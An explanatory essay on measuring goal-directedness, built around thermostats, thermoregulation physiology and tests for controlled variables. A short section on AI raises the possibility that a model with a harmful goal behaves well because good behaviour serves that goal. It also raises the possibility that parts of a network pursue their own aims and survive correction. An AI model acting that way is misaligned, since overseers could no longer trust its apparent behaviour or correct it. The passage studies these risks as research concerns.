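# Measuring Goal-Directedness in Systems Without a Unified Agent

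## What is a control loop, and what would make a system one agent?

A control loop senses a variable and acts to bring it closer to a reference value. Engineers build control loops into heating systems, ships and chemical plants, and physiologists find them in living bodies, where they hold blood sugar and many other quantities within narrow limits. Control loops matter for measuring goal-directedness, the degree to which a system's behaviour is organised towards an outcome, because they are about the simplest things that seem to have any.

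On a cold night, a thermostat turns on the heater in a bedroom, the sleeper's body starts to shiver, and someone else in the house gets up and lights a fire. All three counteract the cold, and all three do more if the night gets colder. Most people will readily say that the person who lit the fire wants to be warm. They hesitate to say it of the sleeping body, and if they say it of the thermostat, they tend to add that they don't quite mean it. *Goal Encoding in LLMs* (Sen Sharma, Todd et al., 2026) notes that people describe a thermostat as "trying" to hold a temperature whether or not any state inside the device corresponds to that word.

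Some psychologists see less of a gap here. Perceptual control theory holds that behaviour serves to keep an organism's perceptions near reference values. *Perceptual Control Theory* (Powers, Abbott and colleagues, 2011) describes a thermostat that keeps a room's temperature steady despite changes in the weather and the number of people inside, and then uses the same terms to describe a person who brings about a marriage despite disapproving parents and competing suitors. The two cases do share a structure, but how much that shows depends on how little a control loop needs to work.

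### How a thermostat holds a temperature

A thermostat's sensor measures the temperature of the room, which is the controlled variable. The dial sets the reference value, say 20 °C. The device subtracts the reading from the reference value to get the error. The error drives the effector, the part of the loop that acts, which here is the heater. Cold air outside is a disturbance, an external influence that would change the room's temperature if nothing opposed it. The heater warms the room, the warmer room raises the reading, and the smaller error turns the heater down. Engineers call this negative feedback because the error's effect travels back around the loop and reduces the error.

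Many household thermostats can only switch a heater fully on or fully off. The algebra is simpler for a heater whose output rises in proportion to the error, which is proportional control. The gain, *G*, is how strongly the loop responds to each unit of error. Let *p* be the room's temperature, *r* the reference value, *d* the temperature the room would settle at with the heater off, and *o* the number of degrees the heater adds. Once everything has settled, two statements hold at the same time:

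*p* = *o* + *d*

*o* = *G*(*r* − *p*)

Putting the second into the first gives *p* = *G*(*r* − *p*) + *d*. Collecting the terms in *p* gives *p*(1 + *G*) = *Gr* + *d*, and so

*p* = (*Gr* + *d*) / (1 + *G*)

Powers and colleagues derive a longer version with a separate conversion constant for each stage of the loop; their loop gain is the product of the constants met on one trip round. In both versions the reference value enters with weight *G*/(1 + *G*) and the disturbance with weight 1/(1 + *G*), so raising the gain strengthens the one and weakens the other. With the dial at 20 °C, the equation gives these room temperatures:

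| Gain | Unheated room would be at 0 °C | Unheated room would be at −10 °C | Drop in the room |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0 | −10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 10.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 16.7 | 15.0 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 19.6 | 19.4 | 0.2 |

At a gain of 50, a disturbance of 10 degrees changes the room's temperature by 10/51 of a degree, or about 0.2. The heater's contribution rises from 19.6 degrees to 29.4, which cancels nearly all of the extra cold. The thermostat does this without an outdoor sensor, and it would respond in the same way to an open window.

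Even in the bottom row, the room settles below 20 °C, because a proportional heater would shut off if the error vanished. Raising the gain shrinks the shortfall but makes the loop less stable. Åström and Murray (2020), in *Feedback Systems*, simulate a slow process under proportional control at gains of 1, 2 and 5. After a one-unit change in the reference value, the lasting errors are 0.5, 0.33 and 0.17, as 1/(1 + *G*) predicts, but the swings before settling get larger, and at a gain of 8 the loop becomes unstable. Lag causes this, because the heater is still responding to an old reading when its earlier warmth arrives. A gain of 50 is therefore usable only where the controlled variable follows the effector closely.

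Integral control removes the remaining error by adding to the output a term proportional to the error accumulated over time. That term keeps changing while any error remains, so if the loop settles, it must settle where the error is zero.

### Three things that "an agent" runs together

Philosophers usually describe an agent as having much more than the subtraction, multiplication and perhaps running total that make up the loop so far. Millgram (2013), in *Segmented Agency*, reports a mainstream view on which agents are unified and any disunity is a defect. Versions of this view include the claims that agents do not pursue projects at cross-purposes, that they follow through on their decisions, and that they judge what is worth doing from one point of view. Millgram finds the same idea behind all of them, that of a creature that has worked its goals and judgements into a single consistent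 pattern and acts to fit it.

Millgram thinks this is wrong even about people. He argues that people specialise intensely in one thing and then another, and so live their lives in segments. If he is right, a test of agency that required complete unity would exclude people, who are the clearest examples of agents. It matters more here that "unified" covers several properties, three of which are easy to separate in simple systems.

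A system **pools information** when everything its parts sense is available to every part that selects actions. Suppose two controllers share one thermometer, with one running a heater set to 23 °C and the other running an air conditioner set to 18 °C. Both controllers receive everything the system senses. At 20 °C both machines run against each other, and no component detects the waste. The system pools information, but it has no common ranking of its two goals and makes no predictions.

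**Weighing all ends in one set of preferences.** A single set of preferences determines how much of one end is worth giving up for some of another. Two people do not automatically have such a set. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* points out, Alice has her preferences and Bob has his, but there are none that span the pair. Separate decision-makers can, however, share one set. Radner (2018) defines a team as several decision-makers with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may act on different information, and places the theory of teams between the theory of individual choice and the theory of games. For example, suppose clerks in different cities sell seats on the same flight. They all rank the possible results identically, accepting the same trade-off between empty seats and passengers turned away, but none sees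 what the others have sold. If each sells up to a fixed quota, none of them forecasts anything.

**Choosing by predicted consequences.** A planner chooses actions by predicting and comparing their consequences. To do this it needs a model, which Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* defines as anything an agent can use to predict how its environment will respond to its actions. Suppose a warehouse runs on two planners. One simulates routes for the robots and picks the quickest, while the other forecasts the weather and picks the cheapest heating schedule. Every robot that passes the loading door lets heat out, but the programs exchange no data and nothing weighs travel time against fuel use. The warehouse makes all its choices by predicting consequences, but it has neither pooled information nor a single set of preferences.

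A unified agent is a system that pools its information and weighs all its ends against one another in a single set of preferences. The definition doesn't require prediction, since a system could in principle pool and weigh by fixed rules. A lone thermostat meets it trivially, because it has only one reading and one end. The person at the hearth meets it nontrivially, because the same mind holds the feeling of cold and the memory of how much wood is left, and weighs warmth against the bother of getting up. That person also plans, expecting the fire to warm the room. The shivering body has many sensors and effectors, and whether anything brings them together is a question for physiology.

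Some recent definitions of agency rely heavily on prediction. In *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory*, Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) require that a system act towards an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relation changes. They say a thermostat meets only the first requirement. Its designer understood the physics of heating, but the device represents none of it, and its thresholds stay the same whatever happens to the heater. The definition has good reason to exclude thermostats, but meeting it doesn't show that a system is one agent, because it doesn't require pooled information or a single set of preferences.

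Control loops that make no predictions are also still widely used, and they reliably steer many systems towards outcomes without a planner. Åström and Murray cite a survey of controllers on more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong Province, China, in which 94.4% of the controllers used only proportional and integral action, which doesn't involve predicting the system's future state.

### Policies, utility functions and behavioural tests

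Formal work on goals describes what a system does by its policy, the rule that gives the system's action, or the probability of each action, for each observation. A household thermostat's policy is to heat with probability 1 below 20 °C and with probability 0 otherwise. A policy leaves out how the system arrives at its actions, so a device that looked up its answer in a table could have the same policy as one that simulated the whole house.

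A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes, with higher numbers for more preferred outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 0.6. Staying dry but carrying an umbrella has utility 5, getting wet has 0, and staying dry without an umbrella has 10. Taking the umbrella yields 5 for certain, while leaving it yields 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 on average, so the walker should take it. If the three utilities were instead 4, 2 and 8, the outcomes would keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella would average 4.4 against 4 for taking it, so the better choice depends on the gaps between the utilities as well as their order.

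An observer can also write a utility function for the thermostat, such as minus the squared distance from 20 °C, and the heater behaves roughly as if it were maximising that number. But the device stores no such numbers, and the observer could equally have used minus the plain distance. Unlike the walker, the thermostat never chooses between gambles, so its behaviour gives no reason to prefer one set of gaps between utilities to another.

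A behavioural test uses only what a system does, including how it responds when someone changes its surroundings. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, ran several such tests on GPT-OSS-20B, a language model (an AI system that produces text) from OpenAI. The model had to cross a grid of walls and open squares to a goal, one move at a time, and the researchers compared its moves with the best possible ones. They found no statistically significant change in its performance when they rotated or mirrored the grid, or swapped start and goal. Adding a key with no door to unlock had more effect. The model picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

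Arghal and colleagues give two reasons for caution about tests like these. A system may fail because it lacks the ability, not because it lacks the goal, and a system with a harmful goal may behave well while good behaviour serves that goal. The key example suggests another difficulty, which is that counting moves does not distinguish between two possible explanations. The model may have had one aim and misjudged what keys are for, or a separate tendency to collect keys may have been competing with its navigation.

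### Why the question arises for AI

That last possibility is the main reason to care about unity in AI. Parts of a model may steer towards outcomes even if the whole has no single aim, and someone who looks only for the model's overall goal could miss them. Correcting the model's overall behaviour might leave such a part in place, still able to act when the variable it controls drifts.

*Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Kondor and Ngo, 2025) works out when subagents with different aims could combine in a way that benefits each of them. It represents each subagent as a probability distribution over outcomes and defines the subagent's utility for an outcome as the logarithm of the probability it gives that outcome. Averaging the distributions can never benefit some subagents without harming others. Taking a weighted product of the distributions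 and rescaling it can benefit every subagent, but only if there are at least three possible outcomes, because with two, one subagent's gain is another's loss. Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of subagents have no weights that benefit them all. These theorems assume the subagents rather than identify them in a network. Any probability distribution counts as an agent under this definition, so the theorems don't show that a particular network contains parts that deserve to be called agents.

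Conversely, Miehling and colleagues argue that a group of fairly simple AI agents, interacting with people and with their surroundings, can have a kind of collective agency that its members lack, so inspecting each member would not reveal it.

There is some direct evidence that a small part of a network can redirect the whole. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied a language model that writes code and found 122 attention heads (components that carry information from earlier text to later text) whose outputs encode the next step of a task before the model begins to write it. When they copied those outputs into a run in another programming language, the model usually carried out the copied step in that language's syntax. They also report that models of this size do not reliably hold to a goal when an obstacle appears, whereas a thermostat is good at holding a variable steady against disturbance.

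## How does the body hold its temperature without a central controller?

A healthy person's deep body temperature usually stays within a few tenths of a degree of its normal level, whether they are in a cold store or a hot laundry. Many effectors contribute to this. Muscles shiver, sweat glands wet the skin, and brown fat, a specialised tissue, burns fuel to make heat. Blood vessels in the skin narrow to keep warmth in the body's core and widen to let it out. People also put on coats and move into the shade.

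Many physiologists now think that the effectors that regulate body temperature belong to separate loops, which affect one another mainly by changing that temperature. Their combined activity looks like the work of one controller, and for a long time most physiologists thought that it was.

### A thermostat in the brain

In the 1960s James Hardy and other physiologists applied engineers' control theory to body temperature. Mitchell, Fuller and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting concepts of thermal physiology*, describe the resulting model, which had a single "master controller" in the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. Like a household thermostat, the controller compared one temperature, usually that of the hypothalamus itself, with a set point. When the two differed, it turned on whichever effectors would oppose the change.

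Good evidence supported the model. Warming or cooling a mammal's hypothalamus by about 1 °C can produce the full range of autonomic (involuntary) responses to heat or cold. Some neurons there change their firing rate with temperature. Others fire steadily, and researchers took these to be the source of the reference signal. The model also explained why a feverish patient shivers at 38 °C: the illness has raised the set point, so 38 °C is now too cold. In *Thermoregulation as a non-unified system* (2017), Imeri, a sleep researcher who used to teach the model to medical students, calls it simple, clear and very powerful.

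Later evidence showed that hypothalamic temperature can't be the only temperature the body regulates. In unrestrained pigs, it often drifts by 1 °C without any effector appearing to respond, although experimenters can trigger effectors by changing it by a few tenths of a degree. Some mammals can also cool the blood on its way to the brain, which cools the hypothalamus without cooling the rest of the core.

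Romanovsky (2007) pointed out in *Thermoregulation* that no experiment had ever found a brain network that computes an average body temperature and coordinates the effectors. The brain would need such a network if, as a defender of the central controller could argue, the controller used an integrated temperature, some weighted average of readings from the skin, spinal cord, abdomen and brain.

### Separate loops and a shared temperature

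In Romanovsky's alternative, each effector has its own loop. He adapted the physiologist Kobayashi's account of how such a loop could work. A sensory neuron fires when the tissue around its sensitive end reaches a certain temperature, and a chain of other neurons carries the signal to an effector cell. When enough of these chains are active, the effector responds. Nothing in the loop computes an average temperature or subtracts it from a reference value.

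The loops use different combinations of sensors. Behaviour such as moving out of the sun depends mostly on skin temperature, which changes before core temperature does. Autonomic responses depend more on core temperature, although skin temperature matters more for shivering and other defences against cold than for defences against heat. Most of this evidence comes from rats, and Romanovsky warns against applying it too readily to humans, because skin temperature matters more in small animals, which warm and cool quickly.

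The loops rarely interfere with one another, even though nothing coordinates them, because their effectors start to act at different temperatures, called thresholds. When a man in light clothes steps out into a cold wind, the blood vessels in his skin narrow, which uses almost no energy. If that keeps enough heat in, his core never cools to the shivering threshold and he doesn't shiver. Otherwise he keeps cooling until he does. The drop in temperature alone triggers the shivering, although an onlooker might suppose that his brain had tried the response that uses less energy, judged it inadequate and ordered the other.

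Imeri attributes this order to evolution, with a cooling or warming body first reaching the thresholds of the effectors that use fewer resources. In the heat, Mitchell and colleagues similarly expect people to start changing their behaviour well below the temperature at which they sweat, and their skin vessels to widen before sweating begins. The stages can overlap, since sweating may start long before the vessels have fully widened. Romanovsky's later review, *The thermoregulation system and how it works* (2018), uses the term "interthreshold zone" for the range of body temperatures in which no effector is active.

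### A body with two thresholds

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how much two unconnected loops can do. In this example, a body produces 100 W of metabolic heat and passively loses 10 W for each degree it is warmer than the air. Shivering adds 200 W for each degree the body is below 36.5 °C, and sweating removes 300 W for each degree it is above 37.2 °C.

The body stops warming or cooling when the heat coming in equals the heat going out. In air at 7 °C, writing *T* for the body's temperature, this means

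100 + 200(36.5 − *T*) = 10(*T* − 7)

so *T* = 7,470/210, or about 35.6 °C. In air at 42 °C the passive flow reverses and the air heats the body, so sweating has to remove that heat as well as the body's own:

100 = 10(*T* − 42) + 300(*T* − 37.2)

This gives *T* = 11,680/310, or about 37.7 °C. In air at 27 °C, a body at 37.0 °C passively loses exactly 100 W. This body temperature lies between the thresholds, so neither effector acts.

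| Air | Body with no effectors | Body with both | Shivering | Sweating | Body without shivering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 °C | 17.0 °C | 35.6 °C | 186 W | 0 W | 17.0 °C |
| 27 °C | 37.0 °C | 37.0 °C | 0 W | 0 W | 37.0 °C |
| 42 °C | 52.0 °C | 37.7 °C | 0 W | 143 W | 37.7 °C |

With both effectors working, a 35-degree change in air temperature changes body temperature by only about 2 degrees. Each loop follows the same equation as the proportional heater. Shivering has a gain of 200/10 = 20, so it reduces any shortfall below its threshold to 1/21 of what it would be without shivering. In the coldest air, this reduces the shortfall from 19.5 degrees to 0.9.

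In air at 27 °C, the body is at 37.0 °C because it needs to be 10 degrees warmer than the air to lose 100 W. No part of the system stores that temperature as a target. An observer with only the air and body temperatures might still conclude that one controller was at work. A single proportional loop fitted to the coldest and hottest cases has a gain of about 16 and a set point of 36.8 °C, which no part of the system stores either. In air at 27 °C, this loop would keep the body at 36.8 °C, only 0.2 degrees from the true figure.

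Romanovsky uses the term "balance point" for the temperature at which such a system settles. He wanted it to replace "set point", so that physiologists would stop searching for a set point in the brain and study the factors that contribute to thermal balance. In the example, those factors are the two thresholds, the two gains, the metabolic heat, the rate of passive heat loss and the air temperature. The thresholds are real properties of the loops, and shifting them moves the balance point, but neither threshold is itself the balance point.

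Mitchell and colleagues illustrate the same idea with a water tank. One float opens a drain as the water rises, and another opens an inlet as it falls. If someone pours water in steadily, the level climbs until water drains out as fast as it arrives, then stays constant. Nothing in the tank sets a target level, although changing the length of a lever would change where the water settles.

Removing shivering eliminates the body's defence against cold and leaves its defence against heat unchanged, as the last column of the table shows. Cutting one output of a central controller would have the same effect, so this result alone doesn't distinguish the two designs. Destroying a central controller, however, would remove both defences.

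A shared temperature coordinates the loops only if their thresholds are in the right order. Suppose shivering started below 37.2 °C and sweating above 36.5 °C. In air at 27 °C, the body would settle at 36.8 °C, producing 83 W of heat by shivering while losing 85 W by sweating. Its temperature would be normal, but it would be wasting energy, like a heater and an air conditioner with overlapping settings.

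### Fever and shock

Fever raises the set point in the older model. Imeri explains that in the newer model, fever shifts the thresholds of the separate loops, which moves the balance point.

Raising both thresholds in the example by 2 degrees reproduces the course of a fever. In air at 27 °C, a body at 37.0 °C is then 1.5 degrees below its shivering threshold, so it produces 300 W of heat by shivering. It warms until it settles at 38.4 °C, where shivering produces only 14 W. When the illness passes and the thresholds return to normal, the body is well above its sweating threshold and loses nearly 370 W by sweating.

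Hard exercise can produce almost the same body temperature as the patient's fever, but with the opposite effectors active. If metabolic heat rises to 500 W and the thresholds don't change, the runner's body settles at 38.5 °C while sweating removes 385 W of heat.

Both models can explain these cases, because the thresholds move together or not at all. In severe illness they can move separately. Endotoxin, a substance from bacteria, causes fever in rats at low doses and shock at high ones. Romanovsky reports that in shock the hypothalamic temperature at which rats start to produce extra heat falls by 2 °C. The temperature at which their tail vessels widen to release heat falls by a few tenths of a degree or not at all. A single set point can't explain this difference, because it would move both thresholds together.

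When the thresholds are this far apart, the body's temperature largely follows its surroundings between them. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* therefore classifies thermal states by both the width of the interthreshold zone and the level of the balance point. The zone can be narrow or wide during a fever, but it is always wide during a regulated fall in temperature.

Critics have objected that an animal in shock needs to keep its skin vessels narrow to maintain its blood pressure, so it can't use them to lose heat. Romanovsky answers that the reason for the response doesn't matter, because the question is whether the thresholds can move independently. This answer is convincing against a controller with a single set point shared by all effectors. It is less convincing against a more elaborate controller that balances blood pressure against temperature and sends each effector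 its own command. Testing for such a controller requires experiments on the brain.

### Lesions in the rat hypothalamus

Almeida, Steiner and colleagues (2006), in *Neural Substrate of Cold-Seeking Behavior in Endotoxin Shock*, destroyed parts of the hypothalamus in rats and tested what the animals could still do. Their targets included the preoptic area, at the front of the hypothalamus, which physiologists used to call the "thermoregulatory center", and the dorsomedial hypothalamus, further back. They destroyed the target on both sides of the brain by passing a current through an electrode. In control rats, they stopped the electrode 2 mm above the target and left the current off.

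The researchers then tested the rats in two ways. In one test, they confined each rat to a short stretch of a channel at about 17 or 28 °C, where it had to rely mostly on autonomic responses. In the other, the rat could choose where to stay along the whole two-metre channel, which ran from 15 °C at one end to 30 °C at the other.

When confined, rats without a preoptic area could not maintain their body temperature in the cold (P < 0.001) or the heat (P = 0.003). The researchers cut the heat test from two hours to one because the rats overheated and risked heat stroke. Yet rats with the same lesion behaved normally when they could move about. They sought warmth in the cold and after an injection of menthol, which stimulates cold sensors. They sought cooler places in the heat and after a drug that stimulates warmth sensors. A low dose of endotoxin also gave them a normal fever.

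If the preoptic area had contained a single controller for all the effectors, these rats should have lost their thermal behaviour too. Their autonomic defences against heat and cold failed together, so the result doesn't rule out a single controller for those responses.

Damage to the dorsomedial hypothalamus had more selective effects. Confined rats with this lesion lost their autonomic defence against cold (P < 0.001) but kept their defence against heat, like the illustrative body without shivering. When free to move, rats with the lesion still sought cool places in response to heat, but they no longer sought the cold after a high dose of endotoxin, as intact rats do (P = 0.04). The lesion therefore made body temperature fall further in the cold but less during endotoxin shock.

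To explain this, Wanner, Almeida and colleagues (2017) ran a larger study with 225 rats, *Cold-Induced Thermogenesis and Inflammation-Associated Cold-Seeking Behavior...* They first confirmed the earlier findings. After the air cooled from 28 to 10 °C over two hours, rats with large lesions were about 2.9 °C colder than controls. When the air warmed from 26 to 32 °C, the two groups heated up almost equally, by 1.3 and 1.4 °C. After a high dose of endotoxin, control rats moved to places up to 4.8 °C cooler on average, while rats with lesions moved to places only 1.8 °C cooler.

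To find the single switch between fever and falling temperature that they suspected the region contained, the researchers made small lesions at different points in 83 rats and mapped which damage impaired which response. Heat production in the cold depended most on an area near the top of the region, and cold-seeking in shock depended on a separate site near the bottom, so there was no single switch. The large lesions had destroyed both areas.

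Romanovsky is an author of both studies, so much of this evidence comes from the laboratory that proposed the theory. But the result for the preoptic area also has support from elsewhere. Almeida and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which animals with similar lesions still pressed levers to warm or cool themselves.

More generally, lesions show which tissue a response needs, but the command to respond may originate elsewhere. If a central controller sent its commands for heat production through the dorsomedial hypothalamus, destroying that region would remove the same defence without damaging the controller. Recordings from intact pathways can help, because they show whether different effectors respond to the same signal.

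### Four nerve outflows and one relay

One laboratory recorded four outflows from the nervous system in anaesthetised rats. Two went to blood vessels, in the tail and in the skin of the back, and one went to brown fat. The fourth went to the hind legs through fusimotor fibres, which adjust the muscles' sensitivity to stretch. Cooling the skin activated all four, but at quite different temperatures. Core temperature had the most influence on the outflow to the tail, followed by those to the back skin, the brown fat and the leg muscles. The researchers concluded that each outflow had its own pathway and its own temperature sensors in the brain.

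Different thresholds alone would not show this, because four effectors could respond to different levels of one signal. How strongly core temperature influences each effector is better evidence. If every effector received the same integrated temperature, one degree of core cooling would be equivalent to the same amount of skin cooling for all of them. The ranking in these rats suggests that the equivalent amount differs between effectors, at least if the ranking reflects how each outflow weights core against skin temperature and not just how strongly it responds overall.

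Yet all four outflows stopped when the researchers inhibited neurons in the medullary raphe, a narrow region of the brainstem. *Central control of body temperature* (Morrison, 2016) describes an experiment in which inhibiting neurons in this area lowered a conscious animal's brain temperature by about 14 °C when the surroundings were at 15 °C.

The raphe could be necessary for every output without deciding any of them, so its necessity does not show that it is a central controller. A heater, a fan and a dehumidifier can each have their own control and still all stop when someone turns off the electricity at the fuse box. Morrison's model likewise has separate groups of neurons in the raphe for narrowing the skin vessels, activating brown fat and shivering.

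The shared relay partly supports the central model, because the loops aren't independent along their whole length. Anything that affects the raphe broadly will affect several of them together. For example, stimulating one type of receptor there can completely block a fever. The loops can still differ in their thresholds and in their responses to skin and core temperature, but a single injury to the relay could disable them all. The recordings covered only responses to cold, so they don't show whether the defences against heat depend on the same relay.

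### How much does the brain integrate?

Morrison makes a stronger case for central integration by tracing the pathway further up. In his model, signals from the skin travel through the spinal cord and brainstem to the preoptic area, where they combine with information about the brain's own temperature. Warm-sensitive neurons in the preoptic area inhibit heat production and the narrowing of blood vessels in the skin. Cooling the skin or the core weakens this inhibition, which triggers both responses.

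The same arrangement would explain why fever usually raises several thresholds at once. During an infection, the signalling molecule prostaglandin E2 acts on the preoptic area. Morrison proposes that it inhibits the warm-sensitive neurons for the skin vessels, for brown fat and for shivering, so all three effectors become more active together. When oxygen or glucose runs short, other signals reach the network and suppress heat production that the body couldn't sustain.

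This is integration, but much less than the master controller was supposed to do. In the model, each effector has its own group of warm-sensitive neurons, with parallel pathways leading from them. Skin and core temperatures are combined several times, and the loops share much of their information, but no single error signal has to reach every effector.

Parts of the model are also uncertain. Morrison says that much of the direct evidence for the role of the warm-sensitive neurons is still missing. He also regards the preoptic area as the primary site for organising fever, which is hard to reconcile with the normal fevers in Almeida and colleagues' rats. However, those rats could move to a warmer place, so they may have reached the same temperature in a way that relied less on the preoptic area.

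Mitchell and colleagues accept that the effectors have separate controls but see no reason to give up negative feedback or the set point. In their view each effector has a set point of its own, which is the body temperature at which its activity starts to rise above the resting level. They write the rule as

*R* − *R*₀ = *α*(*T* − *T*₀)

where *R* is the effector's output, *R*₀ its resting output, *α* its gain and *T*₀ its set point. The two effectors in the illustrative body follow this rule, with set points of 36.5 and 37.2 °C. Harold Hammel had already defined set points in this way in 1965, and Mitchell and colleagues consider the single set point for the whole body an aberration that came later. They treat "balance point" as another name for what engineers call the operating point. On this matter they and Romanovsky disagree mostly about words, and no experiment could decide between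 them.

Like a room with a proportional heater, a body under a steady thermal load keeps some temperature error for as long as the load lasts. Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues (2025), in a second review with the same main title, say there is no evidence in any animal of integral control of body temperature, which would remove that error. They do find evidence that the body responds to the rate of temperature change. Temperature sensors in the skin fire most strongly while the skin is warming or cooling, which lets the effectors act sooner but doesn't change the temperature at which the body settles.

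Mitchell and colleagues think the body regulates an integrated temperature, which physiologists approximate as *w* times core temperature plus (1 − *w*) times skin temperature. But they add that *w* differs between effectors and is lower for human behaviour than for sweating. If so, each effector has a slightly different integrated temperature. Speaking of *the* regulated temperature is then a useful simplification, and finding out what a particular loop controls requires a separate test.

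Physiologists also disagree about whether the loops only react. People resting in a warm room start to sweat more within 1.5 seconds of beginning to exercise, too soon for the extra heat to have stimulated their temperature sensors enough to cause it. Mitchell, Maloney and colleagues call this feedforward control, a response to a cue that a disturbance is coming, and report that it improves with learning. *The thermoregulation system and how it works* holds that physiological effectors do not use feedforward signals. The sweating experiment suggests that this can be true only of signals from temperature sensors, and that sweat glands also respond to some other cue that comes with starting to exercise and normally precedes the heat.

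## How can an observer find out what a loop controls?

Physiologists long thought that the body controls the temperature of the hypothalamus, until they found that in pigs this temperature drifts without any response. Such mistakes are easy to make because an observer usually sees several fairly steady variables and can't look inside the system to see which of them it senses. William Powers, the founder of perceptual control theory, proposed the Test for the Controlled Variable to identify the right one from the outside. The test uses the fact that a working control loop keeps disturbances from having their full effect on the variable it controls.

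### The test, step by step

Suppose a visitor wants to know whether a house has a thermostat, and what it controls. The visitor could proceed like this:

1. Guess a variable that the system might control, such as the temperature of the living room.
2. Choose a disturbance and work out from physics how far it would move that variable if nothing opposed it. If the weather turns 10 degrees colder, a room with a fixed supply of heat eventually gets 10 degrees colder too.
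3. Let the disturbance act and compare. With a thermostat whose gain is 50, the room cools by only 0.2 degrees.
4. Look for whatever opposes the disturbance. In this case, the boiler is burning more gas.
5. Block the sensor or the effector and repeat the disturbance. If someone freezes the thermometer's reading, or locks the boiler at its present output, the room should cool by the full 10 degrees.
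6. If the variable moves as far as physics predicts in step 3, discard the guess and try another. If it doesn't, try other disturbances that would separate this guess from its rivals.

For a proportional loop, step 3 also gives the gain, because the predicted movement divided by the observed one is 1 + *G*.

Disturbing a system is a much better way to find out what it controls than just watching it. Marken (2014), in *Doing Research on Purpose*, describes a computer demonstration in which three cars all seem to be following a red one around the screen on purpose. Only one of them controls its distance from the red car, and the other two happen to travel along the same path. When the user pushes the red car off its course, the car that controls its distance goes after it and the others carry on as before.

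The test can rule out only a variable the observer has thought of. Marken (2009), in *You Say You Had a Revolution*, suggests that a beaver building a dam may be controlling the sound of running water, with silence as the reference value. An experimenter could play that sound through a loudspeaker. If the beaver piles material around the loudspeaker until the sound can't be heard, the sound remains a possible controlled variable. If the beaver ignores it, the sound is probably not what it controls, but it could still be controlling the depth of the pond. Marken says that nobody had run the test systematically on beavers, although some observations suggest that they control the sound.

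Marken also thinks the test can work in conversation. To find out whether someone is controlling their self-respect, the experimenter makes a mildly disrespectful remark and treats anger or contradiction as resistance. This version lacks step 2, because the experimenter can't use physics to predict how far the remark would lower the person's self-respect if they let it pass. Without that prediction, the experimenter can't show that the reaction kept anything steady.

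### A tracking experiment

Marken's standard experiment is much easier to measure. A participant uses a mouse to keep a cursor on a fixed target while a computer adds a smoothly varying random push to the cursor's position. The participant can see the cursor but not the push. In one 60-second run, the cursor's root-mean-square distance from the target was 10.6 pixels, about 1% of the range over which it could move, and the mouse's movements were nearly a mirror image of the push.

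Marken then tried to predict the mouse movements in two ways. A regression that treated the cursor as a stimulus and the mouse movement as a response explained 5% of the variance in the mouse's position, or 12% with a 600-millisecond allowance for reaction time. A simulated control loop that received the same pushes explained 99%.

This 99% result is strong evidence that the participant controlled the cursor's position, or something very close to it, but weak evidence about the mechanism. Anything that keeps the cursor on the target has to move the mouse by an amount equal and opposite to the push, so any good controller would fit about as well.

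In another of Marken's tasks, a stimulus–response model and a control model fit equally well until he added a disturbance. The cursor changed colour at random, and the participant had to move it to an upper target when it was blue and a lower one when it was yellow. With nothing pushing the cursor, each model explained 91% of the variance. When Marken added a push, the control model still explained 87%, but the stimulus–response model explained only 47%. The stimulus–response model used only the colour. It would presumably have done better with the push as a second stimulus, but the participant could detect the push only through its effect on the cursor.

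People are bad at spotting controlled variables even when someone else supplies the disturbances. In *Control blindness*, Willett, Marken and colleagues (2017) showed viewers a film of two people at a whiteboard, each using a pen to pull one end of a knotted pair of rubber bands. One person moved their pen about, and the other had been told to keep the knot over a dot. None of the first 102 viewers worked out this instruction. Many thought the second person was copying the first or drawing something. In an online sample, 13% of people new to the film got it right. Of the viewers told to watch the knot, 5 of 40 were right, compared with 4 of 39 told to watch the pen, so directing attention to the knot made no real difference.

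A simulated loop that controlled only the position of the knot reproduced the second person's pen movements with a correlation of 0.98. However, mirroring the first pen would have produced nearly the same movements, so the correlation alone doesn't rule it out. An observer could test this by tugging at the knot while the first pen stays still. The second person will pull the knot back if they are controlling its position, but won't react if they are only mirroring the first pen.

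### Why correlations mislead

A researcher who can't disturb a system might hope to learn its structure from records of how its variables change together. Kennaway (2015), in *When causation does not imply correlation*, shows that control loops can defeat this approach. One of the simulations uses integral control. With *p* for the controlled variable, *o* for the action, *d* for the disturbance and a reference value of zero, the loop follows two rules:

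*p* = *o* + *d*

rate of change of *o* = −*kp*

The constant *k* sets how quickly the loop corrects an error. Kennaway let the disturbance wander slowly at random and measured the correlation between each pair of variables:

| Pair | Direct causal link | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Action and controlled variable | Yes, in both directions | 0.002 |
| Disturbance and controlled variable | Yes | 0.043 |
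| Disturbance and action | No | −0.999 |

The disturbance affects the action only through the controlled variable, yet the controlled variable has almost no correlation with either of them.

The two rules explain these numbers. Over a long period, a quantity that stays within bounds has no correlation with its own rate of change, because it passes through each value about as often on the way up as on the way down. In this loop *p* is proportional to the rate of change of *o*, so the correlation between *p* and *o* is zero. The correlation between *d* and *p* therefore equals the standard deviation of *p* divided by that of *d*. In Kennaway's run the disturbance varied 23.2 times as much as the controlled variable, so this correlation is 1/23.2, or 0.043. The correlation between *d* and *o* is then −√(1 − 0.043²), or −0.999.

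Better control would therefore bring the 0.043 closer to zero. Kennaway already treats it as indistinguishable from zero, which is reasonable for a record of that length. However, only the correlation between the action and the controlled variable is zero in principle.

Human data show the same pattern. Marken reports that when Powers ran a tracking task, the correlation between cursor and hand movements was close to zero, while the correlation between the unseen disturbance and hand movements was about −0.99. Marken finds this paradoxical because only the cursor could have guided the hand, yet a lack of correlation strongly suggests a lack of causation. Kennaway's simulation resolves the paradox by showing that the controlled variable does cause the action, but the loop's operation destroys the correlation between them.

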